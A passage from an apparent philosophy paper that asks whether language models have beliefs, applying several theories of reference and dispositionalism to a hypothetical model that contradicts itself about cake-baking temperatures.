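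It is also a mistake to deny that a model believes something merely because its internal structure is not what folk psychology leads us to expect. Ramsey, Stich and Garon came close to this when they argued that a network without separately stored propositions has no beliefs. Egan objected that ordinary people may have no view about how beliefs are stored. Denying that a coding agent has beliefs on these grounds also gives up a useful explanation. If the agent keeps changing the wrong file, it helps to know that it has misidentified where the bug is, however it represents this.

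Both are mistakes about what a model is like or what belief requires, and the same experiments can help correct them. A supposed belief hardly counts as a belief if it does not affect the model's related answers. But failing to find it in one place in the weights is a poor reason to deny that it exists if it affects all those answers in the right way.

The remaining mistake is to treat a choice of words as a discovery. Suppose two researchers agree about everything a model will do with a fact, what happens inside it, and whether it is conscious. If one calls the state a belief and the other calls it a belief\*, neither has discovered anything the other missed. The choice can still matter, because a word may lead users to trust a system too much, as Shanahan feared. But it cannot settle whether the system deserves moral concern. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that systems with desires may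 have interests, since on one leading theory a being's life goes well when its desires are satisfied. If that is right, a system's interests depend on which states it has, so renaming those states would neither create nor remove interests.

### A model that contradicts itself

A hypothetical model has learned the false claim that people normally bake cakes at 450°F. It gives this temperature when asked, and uses it when writing code for an oven. But when asked to check a recipe for errors, it marks 450°F as a mistake and recommends 350°F. Slocum and colleagues found a similar pattern with the false law of gravity. The verdicts below apply older theories to the hypothetical model, and defenders of those theories might apply them differently.

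| Approach | What it asks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Description theory | Does a state of the model fit, or nearly fit, the folk description of a belief? | No on a strict standard, unclear on a lenient one |
| Causal-historical theory | Is the state of the same kind as the human states for which people introduced the word? | Unknown |
| Dispositionalism | How many of the typical dispositions does the model have? | It is in between believing and not believing |
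| Kind dissolution | Is "belief" a useful category for explaining what models do? | Not for this fact, though it may be for others |

On the description theory, a belief that cakes bake at 450°F should cause the model to state that temperature, use it, and object to recipes that give another. The model's state causes the first two but not the third. Whether the state fits the description well enough to count as a belief depends on how much weight each part of the description has, and Lewis gave no formula for assigning the weights.

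The contradiction matters less on the causal-historical theory. If people introduced "belief" for certain states in human beings, the word refers to whatever kind those states belong to. A model could therefore lack beliefs even if it were perfectly consistent, just as XYZ looks like water but is not, and it could have beliefs even if it were inconsistent. To apply the theory, we would need to know whether human beliefs are sentences in the brain, maps or something else, and how similar a state must be to count as the same kind. A state in a model will differ from a human one in its material but might match it in how it processes information, and the theory does not specify which of these matters.

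Even if one of these theories of reference gave a clear answer, the answer would be about the word "belief". Bishop and Stich's objection would still apply, so we would need a further argument to draw a conclusion about the model.

A dispositionalist only lists what the model will do. Chalmers suggests treating unstable answers the same way, as cases where a system lacks a definite belief but may have one relative to a context. This verdict is the most informative about the single case because it lets us predict when we will get 450°F and when we will get 350°F.

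Someone who favours kind dissolution would ask whether we should sort models' states into beliefs and non-beliefs at all. In this case, knowing that the model "believes" cakes bake at 450°F would lead us to predict wrongly about the recipe. If researchers find that one process retrieves the temperature and another checks text for errors, it would be better to say that instead. But one such case is not enough to dissolve the category. If models use most facts as consistently as they use the capital of France, "belief" will remain a convenient word for what those cases have in common.

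A baker might behave in the same way, telling customers 450°F and setting her oven to it, but correcting it to 350°F whenever she proofreads a recipe. The description theory and dispositionalism imply the same about her as about the model, at least if we set consciousness aside. The causal-historical theory may not, because people introduced the word "belief" for states like hers, among others.

### Denying belief to machines only

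One can consistently say that people have beliefs and language models do not. Jackson and Pettit noted that folk psychology is false of the Taj Mahal without being any less true of people. This view is not strictly eliminativism, because it accepts that beliefs exist and denies only that models have them. It is also easier to defend, since its defenders need not show that folk psychology is a bad theory of people, though they must still find a difference between people and models that matters to belief.

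Several popular reasons for denying that language models have beliefs fail to distinguish models from people. Brains, like models, consist of simple operations, and they probably also spread information over many connections. Models contradict themselves, but that is at most a difference of degree. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, Jessica (2026) recounts an exchange in which an audience member objects to talk of models' beliefs and the speaker replies that it is also unclear what people's beliefs are, or whether they are consistent. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* examines whether models have commitments that resist almost any attempt to debunk them. Even if models have no such commitments, most human beliefs don't resist debunking that way either. For example, someone who believes that Sally is coming to the party will stop believing it on hearing that she is in Canada.

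The case for distrusting what models output about themselves is stronger. Shevlin points out that a system trained on human writing will produce statements about its inner states whether or not it has any. In 2025 Anthropic let a version of its model Claude run a vending machine business, and the model wrote that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. In Sellars's story, Dick also learned from other people how to report his thoughts, but Jones corrected him by watching what he did. A model that learns from text gets no such correction, at least at first. This is a good reason to give less weight to a model's reports than to a person's, but it does not show that the model lacks the states it reports.

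Consciousness would be a relevant difference if belief requires it and models lack it, but both claims are controversial. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object that if aliens contacted us, we could plausibly know that they had beliefs without being sure whether they were conscious. That seems right for a minimal notion of belief, although Schwitzgebel could answer that we also want to know what it is like to be someone who believes something.

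One could also require belief to have the architecture it has in humans. Chalmers considers this chauvinistic, because it would exclude Martians who behaved exactly like believers. The requirement is also risky for anyone who wants to defend the view that humans have beliefs, because we do not yet know what that architecture is.

The requirement that beliefs be functionally discrete could even reverse the usual view that people have beliefs and language models don't. Each memory of a Smallville agent is a separate line in a file. A programmer can delete one line and leave the rest, and can see which lines the agent used to plan, for example, a Valentine's Day party. These lines are closer to what Ramsey, Stich and Garon demanded than anything yet found in a human brain. If human memory works like their Network A, their argument would imply that the agent may have beliefs but its programmers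 have none. Anyone who finds this absurd has a reason to doubt that beliefs must be stored separately.
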